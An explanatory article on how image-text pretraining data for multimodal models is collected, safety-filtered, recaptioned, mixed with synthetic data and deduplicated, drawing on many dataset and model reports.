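# Synthetic Data and Safety Filtering in the Pretraining of Multimodal Models

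## What goes into a multimodal model's pretraining data, and what does safety mean at this stage?

Multimodal models are AI systems that work with more than one kind of data, most often images and text. They learn most of what they can do in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from image-text pairs, which are images with accompanying words. OpenAI trained CLIP, a 2021 model that developers still use to sort such data, on about 400 million pairs, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). Public collections have since passed ten billion. That is too many for people to review, so developers use programs to filter the data, and they use other models to generate some of the text and images. Filtering and generated data both affect what the finished model can depict or describe, so developers use them to make models safer as well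 as more capable.

### From a web page to a training batch

*MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes an open dataset for training image generators. One of the collected images it shows is a textbook poster of a flowering plant with its parts labelled.

Most images of this sort enter a dataset through Common Crawl, an organisation that has archived public web pages since 2008. A program searches the archived pages for image links that carry alt text, the description attached to an image in a page's code. Alt text is mainly for people who use screen readers, but search engines also use it, and many site owners write it with search engines in mind. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular home pages in which 22.1% of images had no alt text and others had filler such as the word "blank". The plant poster's alt text,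 "31.3 A typical plant body contains three basic organs: roots, stems, and leaves", is better than most. It is accurate but leaves out the pink flower, the soil and the magnified root hairs.

The next step is to download the images, and many links fail. For *DataComp*, a benchmark for comparing ways of choosing training data, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) found 88 billion link-and-text pairs in eight years of snapshots. They tried about 40 billion of them and obtained 16.8 billion images.

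Quality filters then discard tiny images, very short texts and pairs whose text does not match the image. Some developers also use an aesthetic score, a model's estimate of how pleasing an image looks. Aubin and colleagues kept only images of at least 512 by 512 pixels with an aesthetic score of 5 or more, and those two rules alone cut their two largest sources from about 2.8 billion images to 91 million. Next, the safety filter uses a set of classifiers to look for sexual, violent or otherwise harmful material. Deduplication then removes copies and near-copies, such as the same poster cropped or saved at another size.

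The images that remain are often recaptioned, meaning that a model writes a caption to replace or supplement the alt text. Machine captions are fuller than alt text but introduce their own mistakes. Aubin and colleagues used four different models to write captions. One wrote two plain sentences about the plant. Another, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, transcribed the labels and described the insets. A third wrongly added that the root hair cell is not the same as the epidermal cell, when root hairs grow out of epidermal cells.

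The last step is mixing. Developers set how often each source and each kind of caption appears in a batch, the group of pairs used for one small update to the model. For *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026), an image generator, the developers kept web captions that matched their images well and chose at random between those and machine captions. They did this because people type "4k" or "high quality" into image generators, and captioning models rarely write such words.

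The order of the steps varies, and it affects how the numbers read.

| | DataComp | MONET |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material | 88 billion links, 16.8 billion images downloaded | 2.9 billion pairs |
| Pairs that reached the safety filter | 16.8 billion | 121.1 million |
| Pairs the safety filter removed | 3.2 billion (19%) | 2.5 million (2.1%) |
| Final dataset | 1.4 billion | 103.8 million |

The share of data that a safety filter removes depends as much on the filter and when it is applied as on the data itself, so the table does not show that the web had become nine times cleaner. Gadre and colleagues ran their safety filter on almost everything they had downloaded, and it also covered offensive text. Aubin and colleagues started from collections that others had already cleaned, and removed most of the images based on size and appearance before searching for harmful ones.

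### CLIP, and what its score measures

Many of these steps depend on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that represents an image or a text in such a way that similar items lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24/25, or 0.96. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

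CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns images into embeddings and one that does the same for text. Training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption relative to the other captions in the batch. This puts the image and text embeddings in a shared space, which makes it possible to compare any image with any sentence. The CLIP score of a pair is the cosine similarity between its image embedding and its text embedding.

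The best-known open datasets use that score as their main quality filter. For *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) dropped every pair below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. For the much larger *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) lowered the threshold to 0.28 for English text (the part known as LAION-2B-en) and 0.26 for everything else, and still discarded about 90% of 50 billion candidates. Gadre and colleagues kept the 30% of pairs with the highest scores. This put the cut-off at 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with a larger version, so a threshold means little without the name of the model that produced the scores.

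The case for filtering by CLIP score is that it improves results on the tests its users chose. Gadre and colleagues trained the same model with the same computing budget on different selections from one pool. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition in photographs, accuracy was 72.3% with the whole pool and 76.4% with the top 30% by CLIP score. Accuracy rose to 79.2% when they also required images to resemble those in ImageNet.

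None of this measures safety, so a pornographic photograph with an accurate caption counts as a good match and passes. Hong and colleagues found large numbers of images from sexually explicit websites in DataComp's data after both the safety filter and the CLIP filter. They also found that the CLIP filter excludes some groups of people more often than others. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues mostly tagged suspect images in LAION-5B instead of deleting them, and advised against using the dataset for deployed products. Developers still trained Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on parts of it. LAION-5B went offline in December 2023 after a researcher identified child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in it.

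CLIP itself does not generate text or images. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and generates text. DatologyAI's *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which developers join a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model with a small connecting network and train the result on image-text data. A text-to-image model takes a written prompt and generates an image. One network encodes the prompt, and a second, in the common "diffusion" design, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image is left. Developers often reuse an existing model as the encoder. Microsoft's *Mage-Flow* (2026), for example, encodes prompts with Qwen3-VL, a finished vision-language model. Reusing pretrained parts limits what any filter can do, because filtering the new image-text pairs does not remove what those parts learned earlier from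 other data.

### Kinds of synthetic data

Synthetic data are training data generated wholly or partly by a model. The term covers several kinds of data, and a finding about one kind may not hold for the others.

The most common kind of synthetic data is a machine-written caption on a real image, as with the plant poster. Other pairs contain a generated image, with text written by a person or a machine. If a model produced both the image and the text, the pair is fully synthetic. About 13% of MONET consists of fully synthetic pairs. To make them, Aubin and colleagues took prompts from their machine captions and from a public collection, instructed a language model to expand them and remove unsafe content, and gave the results to three image generators. They then ran the generated images through the same safety classifiers as the web images.

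Developers also edit or combine real images. The pipeline behind *InternVL-U* (2026), a model that both interprets and generates images, produces editing examples that pair an instruction with an edited image. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes placing clean lettering on varied backgrounds to teach a model to spell. The lettering came from a rendering program rather than a generative model, but the developers still count the resulting images as synthetic.

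### What "safe" data should achieve

Surveys of the field tend to treat safety as a single category. *Data Processing Techniques for Modern Multimodal Models* (Li, Ding and Chen, 2024) divides the subject into quality, quantity, distribution and safety, and discusses toxic content and social bias under safety. In practice, developers pursue at least five safety aims.

One goal of safety at this stage is to keep illegal material out of the dataset. Possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in most countries whether or not anyone trains a model on it, so success means removing the files, regardless of how the model later behaves.

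The other aims concern the trained model. Developers want it to produce fewer sexual or violent images and not to reproduce private or copied images from its training data. They may also want it to lack hazardous knowledge, such as biology that would help someone make a weapon, though researchers have so far pursued this goal mostly in text. And they want the cleaning to add no bias. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, which describes how the company prepared data for its 2022 image generator, covers explicit content, bias and copied images. It also shows that two of these aims can conflict, since the filter against sexual and violent images made the model's pictures of chief executives almost exclusively male.

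Privacy protection can depend on a technical detail, such as where faces are blurred. Gadre and colleagues detect faces in their pool, but they publish it as a table of links, and their download tool blurs the faces by default. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that anyone who uses the dataset has to collect the images from the web again. The faces in those original images are not blurred.

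### Recall, precision and threshold

A safety classifier gives each image a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the developer removes images that score above a chosen threshold. If 10 of 1,000 images are harmful, a threshold of 0.5 might flag 12 images, 6 of them harmful. Recall, the share of harmful images that the filter catches, is then 6/10, or 60%. Precision, the share of flagged images that are harmful, is 6/12, or 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 might flag 60 images, 9 of them harmful, which raises recall to 90% but reduces precision to 15%. The filter would then remove 3 more harmful images, but also 45 more harmless ones.

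If 1% of a billion images are harmful, a filter with 90% recall leaves a million harmful images in the data.

Gadre and colleagues ran their image classifier on 40,000 web images. It flagged 7.2% of them at a threshold of 0.3 and 14.4% at 0.1. They chose 0.1, accepting more false positives in order to miss fewer unsafe images. OpenAI made the same trade-off, and its filters removed about 5% of the training data, most of it harmless by the company's own account. Aubin and colleagues got a similar effect by using three classifiers and deleting any image that at least one of them flagged.

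Precision or recall alone can be misleading. Gadre and colleagues used a program to look for copies of test images. At 90% precision, it had a recall of 80%, while CLIP had a recall of only 2%.

### Why act on the data at all

Developers can also intervene after pretraining, by training the model to refuse unsafe requests or by checking prompts and images while people use it. OpenAI argues for starting earlier because a developer can always teach a model more later, but making it forget is much harder.

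The argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. Users can delete the separate programs that check prompts and outputs, a problem that *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) treats as the main challenge for such models. They can also undo safety training with fine-tuning, a short round of further training on data they choose. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), from Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, adds that a developer cannot recall copies once they are released. The company lists data filtering as the first of its four layers of protection, but the 77 to 98% reductions in vulnerabilities it reports come from the second layer, training after pretraining. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated CSAM, according to the second key update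 to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

The best measurement of filtering's advantage comes from a text-only study, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models from scratch with and without documents related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such material, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer usually undo safeguards added after training. The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the advantage of filtering at ten times and warns that filtering may reduce useful abilities, though O'Brien and colleagues did not observe this.

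It is far less clear whether image models benefit as much from filtering. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) calls filtering a key defence against sexual deepfakes but says its effect on later fine-tuning of diffusion models is not fully understood. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning can reintroduce a concept even after perfect filtering.

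## How are synthetic captions and images made and mixed with web data?

Recaptioning began as a fix for poor alt text and is now the standard way to prepare image-text pairs for an image generator. The Princeton study *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), based on more than 300 controlled experiments, traces the practice to the image generators Parti (2022) and DALL·E 3 (2023). Their developers found that long, descriptive machine captions made a model follow prompts much better, and most text-to-image models since then have used such captions.

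Developers disagree more about generated images than about synthetic captions. Some add millions of generated images to their training data, while others caption billions of photographs by machine but use detectors to exclude images generated by other models.

### From alt text to synthetic caption

In recaptioning, a vision-language model called a captioner receives an image and an instruction. Zeng and colleagues used the one-line instruction "Describe the image in detail using one paragraph." The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), which describes an image generator, presents a longer one. Its captioner describes the attributes of objects and the relations between them, transcribes any visible text in quotation marks, and records watermarks and QR codes in the same pass.

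Some pipelines then merge this description with the alt text. The example below is invented.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Alt text | Marta Oliveira reopens the Harbour Street ferry terminal, Porto, 4 May 2019 |
| Synthetic caption | A woman in a yellow raincoat cuts a red ribbon in front of a low brick building. Behind her, three people hold umbrellas, and a white boat lies at the quay. |
| Merged caption | Marta Oliveira, in a yellow raincoat, cuts a red ribbon to reopen the brick ferry terminal on Harbour Street in Porto. Behind her, three people hold umbrellas, and a white boat lies at the quay. |

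The synthetic caption adds the raincoat, the ribbon and the boat, which the alt text doesn't mention. It omits the woman's name, the city and the occasion because they can't be determined from the image. Merging the two restores most of these details, but in this example it leaves out the date.

Suppose that nobody in the photograph has an umbrella. The captioner can easily add umbrellas anyway, because raincoats and umbrellas often occur together in its training data. Merging does not remove this hallucination if the language model merges the two texts without seeing the image. Merging can also add an error. If Marta Oliveira is one of the people in the background, the merged caption gives her name to the wrong woman.

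Giving the captioner the alt text from the start avoids the separate merging step. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), on an open image generator designed for pages dense with text, gives the captioner both the image and its original caption. *LLaDA-Image* (2026), on another open generator, uses captions written from the image alone.

The last step is to filter out bad captions. Some are easy to catch, such as captions that run far too long or refusals written in place of a description, and Qwen-Image's developers remove both. An invented object is harder to catch because the rest of the caption still matches the image. For their fine-tuning data, *LLaDA-Image*'s developers have one of their two captioning models compare each caption with its image, and they drop captions with invented objects, attributes, relations or text. Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes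 checking specific items instead. One program reads the text in the image, and another identifies named entities such as landmarks, brands and characters. The captioner receives both lists, and the image and its caption enter the training set only if the caption agrees with them.

Tencent's team built these checks because ordinary captioners handle dense text and named entities badly. *Symbiotic-MoE* (2026), which follows Tencent's data standards, gives the same reason.

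### What the new caption adds and what it drops

Synthetic captions describe images in much more detail than raw captions. *Synthetic Captions for Open-Vocabulary Zero-Shot Segmentation* (2025) counted how many object and scene names from its test datasets appeared in each caption, and found about 20 times as many in synthetic captions as in raw ones. A model learns more from each image when its caption names more objects.

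*OpenVision 2* (2025) measured how the choice of captions affects image encoders that feed a vision-language model. Raw alt text gave the worst results. Synthetic captions raised the score from 51.8 to 56.9 on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, and from 238 to 291 on OCR-Bench, a broader test of reading.

Synthetic captions tend to lose information that the image alone doesn't show. Qwen-Image's developers keep a share of raw captions in training because these contain plant names and cartoon characters that synthetic captions often lack. Whether this loss is harmful depends on the aim. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of vision-language models, gives examples from Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of about 3.3 million image-caption pairs. One original alt text names the singer Justin Timberlake, a festival, a town and the exact date. The dataset's makers replaced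 such details with general terms, partly to remove personal information.

Captions without names are better for privacy, but they teach a model less about what a particular orchid looks like. Several developers have chosen to include names for the knowledge they add. In the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), a vision-language model looks for celebrities, fictional characters, species and brands in each image, and the captioner includes their names in the caption. This probably also strengthens the link between real people's names and their faces, which a privacy-minded developer would want to weaken.

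Captions can replace some quality filtering. The MOSS-Image developers kept images with watermarks, blurred faces or compression damage and had the captions mention the flaw, so that the model learns a watermark as something a prompt can ask for or leave out. They had first tried an additional quality filter, which kept 43% of 1.18 billion images. The model trained on the filtered images did worse on most tests, and its score for rendering text fell from 0.52 to 0.12. Each model was trained only once, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the drop in text rendering is hard to explain as noise. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities*, also keep a controlled share of imperfect images and describe the defects. Neither team applies the idea to harmful content, and the largest web sources behind MOSS-Image had already passed through safety filters.

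### Generating the image as well

A developer who generates the images as well as the captions can choose what the images show. For example, Hammoud, Itani and colleagues (2024), in *SynthCLIP*, trained CLIP models only on generated image-caption pairs.

The team started with a list of more than 500,000 concepts from Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary-like database. A language model wrote captions of at most 15 words for each concept. Because a caption about one thing tends to mention others, such as a tree in a caption about a bird, common concepts appear too often. The team corrected for this by counting the concepts in every caption and sampling captions with rare ones more often. Stable Diffusion 1.5 then made one image per caption. At 0.9 seconds per image, 30 million images take about 7,500 hours of processor time, or six and a half days on the team's 48 processors.

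This pipeline filters only the captions, before generating any images. This takes little compute, but it cannot remove images that do not match their captions.

Hammoud and colleagues compared the resulting models with CLIP models trained on two datasets of real pairs. In the table, text retrieval means picking the right caption for an image. The last column shows accuracy on ImageNet without training on its labelled images.

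| Training data | Text retrieval | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million real pairs | 42.9 | 14.9 |
| 3 million synthetic pairs | 46.0 | 9.5 |
| 8.8 million real pairs | 71.7 | 33.6 |
| 8.8 million synthetic pairs | 68.0 | 18.5 |
| 30 million synthetic pairs | 77.1 | 30.5 |

Averaged over all tasks, a model trained on 30 million synthetic pairs matched one trained on 8.8 million real pairs, a ratio of about 3.4 to 1. This ratio was much higher for recognising objects in photographs than for matching images with text. Hammoud and colleagues attribute the weaker results from synthetic data mainly to the difference between generated training images and real test images. After brief further training on the 8.8 million real pairs, the model trained on synthetic data outperformed the one trained on real pairs alone by 9.3%.

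To compare the effects of synthetic captions and images, the team replaced one at a time in the set of 3 million real pairs. At this scale, replacing the captions worked better. Real images with machine captions raised text retrieval by 19.5 points and linear probing, which tests how useful the image embeddings are for classification, by 6.5, but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.5. Generated images with the original captions brought smaller gains, and none when the model had only a few examples to learn from.

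One problem with the generated images was that they sometimes left out things mentioned in their prompts, which also served as their captions. If Stable Diffusion omitted a bench from a scene, for example, the caption was wrong. Recaptioning the images to describe what they actually showed improved image retrieval by 9.6 points.

*Entity-Faithful Repair of Synthetic Supervision for Zero-Shot Image Captioning* (2026) found the opposite when it tried the same remedy on generated pairs for training a captioner. Replacing the original texts with a vision-language model's captions clearly hurt performance. The method that worked detects the objects in the image, verifies them and corrects only the mismatches. Without the detection step, the score on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption resembles human-written ones, fell from 98.5 to 79.8. The two results may be compatible, because CIDEr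 penalises accurate captions that are unlike what people write, while retrieval does not, at least not directly.

The choice of language model also mattered more than the careful sampling. Random sampling of captions lowered text retrieval scores by 2.7 points, whereas switching from Mistral 7B to the larger Vicuna 33B lowered them by 9.5.

The strongest argument for generating images is that it can cover rare subjects. Hammoud and colleagues picked ten classes that were on their concept list but never appeared in the larger real dataset's captions. The model trained on 8.8 million synthetic pairs identified them with 60% accuracy, against 44% for the model trained on real pairs. Ten classes are few, and the team calls the result preliminary. Controlling the concept list would also let a developer leave out unsafe subjects. However, even this "entirely synthetic" dataset depends on web data,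 because Stable Diffusion learned from web images, including whatever the filters of the time had missed.

### Rendered pages and combined images

A rendering program can draw a bar chart from a table of numbers or lay out a document from a text file, so the developer knows every value and word in the picture without needing a captioner.

Qwen-Image's developers use this approach to teach the model to render text, especially Chinese characters that seldom appear in photographs. Their programs print paragraphs on plain backgrounds, place writing on paper or wooden boards in realistic scenes, and fill in templates for slides and app screens. They discard any paragraph containing a character that the font lacks. Such images make up about 5% of the training data. Zeng and colleagues found that rendering long text depends heavily on specialised data of this kind. They tested twelve datasets separately,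 and only a text-rich collection produced a model that could render long text at all well.

Combined images are most useful for teaching a model to edit. Wang and colleagues take a photograph and have one model outline an object and another remove it. They then use the altered picture as the "before" and the original photograph as the "after" for an instruction such as "add a lamp", so the training target is a real image. They found that models trained only on constructed pairs tend to produce edits that look pasted on, so they also collect natural pairs, such as neighbouring video frames or photographs of the same product in two states.

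### Ways of mixing

The simplest way to combine synthetic captions with web data is to replace every image's alt text with a machine caption. Zeng and colleagues trained their final model this way. Replacing the alt text removes names, rare facts and any wording that resembles what people type into a prompt.

Sampling avoids some of that by choosing a caption at random each time an image comes up in training. MOSS-Image uses the original caption 20% of the time and a machine caption 80% of the time, split evenly between short, medium and long versions (about 27% each). LongCat-Image uses four levels of detail, from a list of objects to a full photographic description, with probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20% and 65% respectively.

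A developer can also use both captions for the same image at once. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CLIPS*, train a CLIP model with the average of two losses:

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log p(webᵢ) + log p(syntheticᵢ) ]

N is the number of images in the batch. For image i, p(webᵢ) is close to 1 if the image's embedding is much nearer to its own web caption than to the other web captions in the batch. p(syntheticᵢ) is the same quantity for synthetic captions. The loss falls when the model matches each image with both of its captions.

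In *CLIP with Quality Captions*, Vasu, Pouransari and colleagues at Apple (2024) tested the value of using both. They trained the same model on separate sets of 12 million image-caption pairs, then adapted it to detection (finding objects and drawing boxes around them) and segmentation (labelling every pixel). Higher scores are better.

| Images | Captions | Detection | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
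| DataComp | Web | 42.4 | 43.9 |
| DataComp | Web and synthetic | 44.6 | 47.8 |
| Conceptual 12M | Web | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Conceptual 12M | Web text rewritten by language models or people | 43.9 | 46.1 |

In the DataComp rows, a captioning model wrote the synthetic captions from the images. The rewritten captions in the last row were based only on the existing text, not the images, and they hardly helped. This suggests that the gain comes from new visual information rather than better prose. The comparison does not include a DataComp model trained only on synthetic captions, so it does not show how much the web captions still contributed.

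In tests that compare a mixture of real and synthetic captions with each kind alone, the mixture usually wins. *HQ-CLIP* (2025) tried five ratios of raw to model-enriched text, including each kind alone, and a blend worked best. *Pushing the Frontier of Audiovisual Perception with Large-Scale Multimodal Correspondence Learning* (2025) made the comparison for a model of video and sound, keeping the number of training samples fixed. Synthetic captions alone beat real captions alone, and a mixture of one real caption to ten synthetic ones beat both.

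Reweighting acts on whole datasets instead of single captions. Zeng and colleagues had 168 million images from twelve sources, including 98 million from a single collection of Flickr photographs. Drawing equally from all twelve raised their score for rendering long text from 0.21 to 0.34 and slightly improved scores on two tests of how well images follow prompts. They then removed the weakest source and tried giving each remaining source, one at a time, three or five times its share. None of these variants beat equal weights overall.

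Equal weighting means repeating the small datasets many times, which seems to do little harm. With 400,000 images from each of eleven datasets, the model trained on 4.4 million different images instead of about 88 million, and its scores barely changed. Using several different captions for each image also helped when there were few images.

### How much of the caption to use

Liu and colleagues cut synthetic captions from 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 64, 32 and 16 and trained CLIP models of three sizes on each length. Shortening the captions helped at every model size, although shortening web captions usually hurts CLIP models. The models generally did best with synthetic captions of 32 tokens (one or two sentences).

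When Liu and colleagues shortened the synthetic captions, keeping a random sentence or a random unbroken stretch worked better than always keeping the beginning or picking scattered words. They suspect that variety and coherence both help, because the model gets a different part of the description each time and each part still makes sense. In their final design, the matching task uses one random sentence, and a separate part of the network learns to write the full synthetic caption from the image and the web caption, so the remaining sentences are still used in training. The best model found the right caption for an image 76.4% of the time on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs.

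Image generators show the opposite result. *Lens* (2026) compared small generators trained on brief captions, detailed captions and an even mixture of the two, and detailed captions alone did best. Zeng and colleagues varied the share of long captions in smaller steps and scored the models on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the objects a short prompt asks for.

| Share of long captions in training | Score with the original short prompts | Score after a language model expands the prompts |
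|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.73 |

A model trained only on long captions scores very poorly in the middle column and very well in the right-hand one. Much of its weakness came from unfamiliarity with short text, since repeating the same short prompt twelve times raised its score from 0.17 to 0.49. The best mixture therefore depends on whether the finished product rewrites users' prompts.

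The difference between CLIP and image generators makes sense given their tasks. CLIP compresses a caption into one embedding and only needs to pick out the matching image in a batch, so one distinctive sentence is often enough. An image generator has to draw everything, and it cannot learn to connect a detail with words if the caption omits that detail.

### Why some developers keep AI-generated images out

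Many of the developers who rely most on machine captions reject machine-made images from the web. Tencent's team began with over 10 billion images, ran a detector for AI-generated ones, and dropped entire sources that contained a high proportion of them. They say such images distort the natural distribution of the data and make training less likely to converge on a good solution. *Symbiotic-MoE* also combines a detector with blocked web domains. *Z-Image* (2025) trained its own classifier to detect generated images, citing the findings of Google's Imagen 3. The MOSS-Image team removed generated images and duplicates, which together cut its collection from about 5 billion images to 3 billion.

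The most concrete complaints about training on AI-generated images concern texture. LongCat-Image's developers write that even a small fraction of such images gave their model's output a "plastic" or "greasy" look. They say the model settles early on a narrow style, which makes training appear to go well but limits how realistic its output can become in later stages. The training data for *LPM* (2026), a model that restores damaged or low-quality video, excludes generated images because many have overly smooth surfaces and too little fine, irregular detail. Wang and colleagues remove them because hidden artefacts limit the quality a model can reach. Qwen-Image's developers list visual artefacts, distorted text, biases and hallucinations as problems, and say that the only synthetic images they use are ones they render themselves.

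Models can gradually degrade when they train on one another's output over several generations, but these teams mostly describe a separate problem, which is harm within a single round of training.

Their reasons are plausible, and several teams report similar problems, but these are still mostly accounts of in-house experience. The controlled evidence from Zeng and colleagues is less one-sided. Their data included three collections of generated images, from Midjourney among other sources. Removing these lowered the score on PRISM, a test of how well an image follows its prompt and how good it looks. Removing the real photographs lowered the score on another prompt-following test, so both kinds of image seem to help. However, PRISM uses a vision-language model as the judge, which may well favor the glossy look that LongCat-Image's developers were trying to get rid of.

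The kind of generated image matters too. Zeng and colleagues used published collections from known generators, whereas a web crawl brings in images from any model and of any quality. Several developers exclude generated images found on the web but produce their own. Wang and colleagues fine-tune existing generators on specialised tasks such as virtual clothes fitting and keep the outputs that pass their checks, including a check that the image does not look generated. LongCat-Image's developers state that they rigorously exclude all AI-generated data before the final tuning stages, but they also describe adding generated images of rare concepts, at a low ratio, in the middle of training. These statements conflict if read literally, but the developers probably mean that they exclude images of unknown origin and allow their own.

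### How far a ratio carries over

A mixing ratio's success in one experiment is weak evidence that it will work in another. Vasu and colleagues ran one of the few comparisons at two scales. With 12 million pairs, adding synthetic captions improved detection by 2.2 points and segmentation by 3.9. With 1.28 billion pairs and much longer training, the gains shrank to 0.5 and 1.4. Good captions appear to partly make up for a shortage of data. Training on 12.8 million pairs with synthetic captions gave almost the same detection score (44.2) as training on 128 million without them (44.6). Developers who already have billions of pairs should therefore expect smaller gains.

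*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) found that an image encoder pretrained on regenerated captions only slightly outperformed one pretrained on alt text.

Synthetic captions can improve a model on one task and make it worse on another. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) trained on videos from Facebook and Instagram, and synthetic captions significantly improved retrieval but made the model worse at classifying videos. Its developers blamed repetitive phrasing, which they found in about 3% of the captions, and had a language model rewrite the captions more vividly in under 30 words. In SynthCLIP, pairing real images with machine captions also improved retrieval but slightly worsened recognition on ImageNet. Missing breed and species names may partly explain the ImageNet result, since many of its categories are particular breeds and species, which a captioner tends to call a dog or a bird.

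The best ratio of synthetic to web captions may also depend on the captioner. Zeng and colleagues trained the same generator on captions from five vision-language models and found substantial differences in the results. A ratio chosen with a weak captioner may therefore include too few synthetic captions for a strong one.

The evidence for mixing synthetic and web data is stronger than the evidence for any particular figure. The preference for mixtures also extends to text-only models. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) cites large-scale experiments in which machine-rephrased text reduced the amount of training needed when mixed with natural text, but not when used alone.

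Commercial interest is another reason for caution about the largest claims. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, reports in *20/20 Vision Language Models* that its pipeline raised a vision-language model's average score on 20 public tests by 11.7 points, with the same model design and amount of training. The gain was similar for models of one, two and four billion parameters, which is useful evidence that the benefit of curation as a whole holds across that range. But the pipeline combines deduplication, filtering, reweighting and synthetic data, and the overall figure does not separate their effects. On the 11 tests whose formats had guided the company's synthetic data or mixture, the average gain was 15.4 points. Without the four tests of locating objects in an image, it was 4.8 points.

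## How are duplicates removed, and what does that protect against?

Popular images occur on the web many thousands of times. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) found about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag and about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon in a 440-million-image part of LAION. *VL-Dedup* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (2023) that about 700 million images in that collection, roughly a third, are duplicates.

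Developers remove duplicates because training on the same picture again uses computing time and improves the model little. They also do it because a model trained on many copies of a picture may reproduce it, which matters if the picture is private or under copyright. Deduplication does not target harmful content, so it can reduce 500 copies of a violent photograph to one but will leave that copy in the data.

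### Hashes and embeddings

An exact hash is a short code computed from a file's bytes. Identical files always get the same code, so a program can find them by sorting a list of codes. Changing a single byte gives a completely different code, so this method misses a copy of a picture that someone has merely re-saved.

A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. The common version, pHash, describes an image as a sum of wave patterns and keeps only the broadest ones, which roughly record where the picture is light and dark. The result is a string of 64 bits, and two images count as copies if their strings differ in only a few bits. Shrinking or re-saving an image barely changes the broad patterns, but mirroring or cropping it changes them much more. Aubin and colleagues found that mirrored and cropped copies can be as far apart as unrelated images, so no threshold reliably separates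 these copies from unrelated images. Perceptual hashes are also used to match images against lists of known illegal ones.

Comparing embeddings can catch these altered copies. SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection) is a network trained to give an image and its edited versions similar embeddings. CLIP embeddings are an alternative, but at a loose similarity threshold, two photographs of different golden retrievers can count as duplicates.

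The table applies the methods to the plant poster from MONET, as an illustration.

| Second image | Exact hash | pHash | SSCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same file at another web address | Match | Match | Match |
| The poster saved at half the size | No match | Match | Match |
| The poster mirrored or cropped | No match | Usually no match | Usually a match |
| Another artist's drawing of the same plant | No match | No match | Usually no match |

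Liu, Wang and colleagues measured the difference on about 6,000 image-caption records. The mild edits were a 12% crop, stronger compression and a small change in brightness. The strong edits were a 35% crop, a slight rotation, a colour shift and a watermark, with half the images also mirrored. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Method | Unedited | Mild edits | Strong edits |
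|---|---|---|---|
| pHash | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| SSCD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CLIP embeddings, strict threshold | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The CLIP result partly shows the risk of choosing a threshold on unedited images. The team had chosen a very strict one that worked perfectly on those images. SSCD has limits too, since it matched only 141 of 2,984 pairs of photographs of the same product from different angles or against different backgrounds, though many developers would want to keep both photographs anyway.

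Pipelines usually start with the methods that need the least compute. Aubin and colleagues removed about 21.6 million images by web address and pHash. They then compared each remaining image with its 64 nearest neighbours by SSCD and treated pairs with a similarity above 0.75 as copies, which removed another 5.2 million. They inspected pairs by hand and found that those above the threshold were crops, flips and watermarked versions. Pairs below it included different frames from one series, which they kept. For *Nucleus-Image* (2026), another image generator, exact hashes removed 3 to 5% of a typical web subset, and near-duplicate clustering removed about 8% more.

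### How OpenAI deduplicated the data for DALL·E 2

OpenAI noticed that internal predecessors of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training images. It generated images for 50,000 prompts from the training data, sorted them by similarity to the matching training image and inspected the closest ones by hand. Only a few hundred were true copies. Almost all of these were simple vector graphics, and every one had near-duplicates in the training data. OpenAI gives the example of a drawing of a clock at one o'clock, where the training data also contain the same clock at two o'clock, three o'clock and so on.

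The obvious way to remove duplicates is to compare every image with every other and keep one from each group of lookalikes, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of images. OpenAI says only that its dataset has hundreds of millions of images. If it had 400 million, comparing each with all the others would take 400 million × 400 million, or 160 quadrillion, comparisons.

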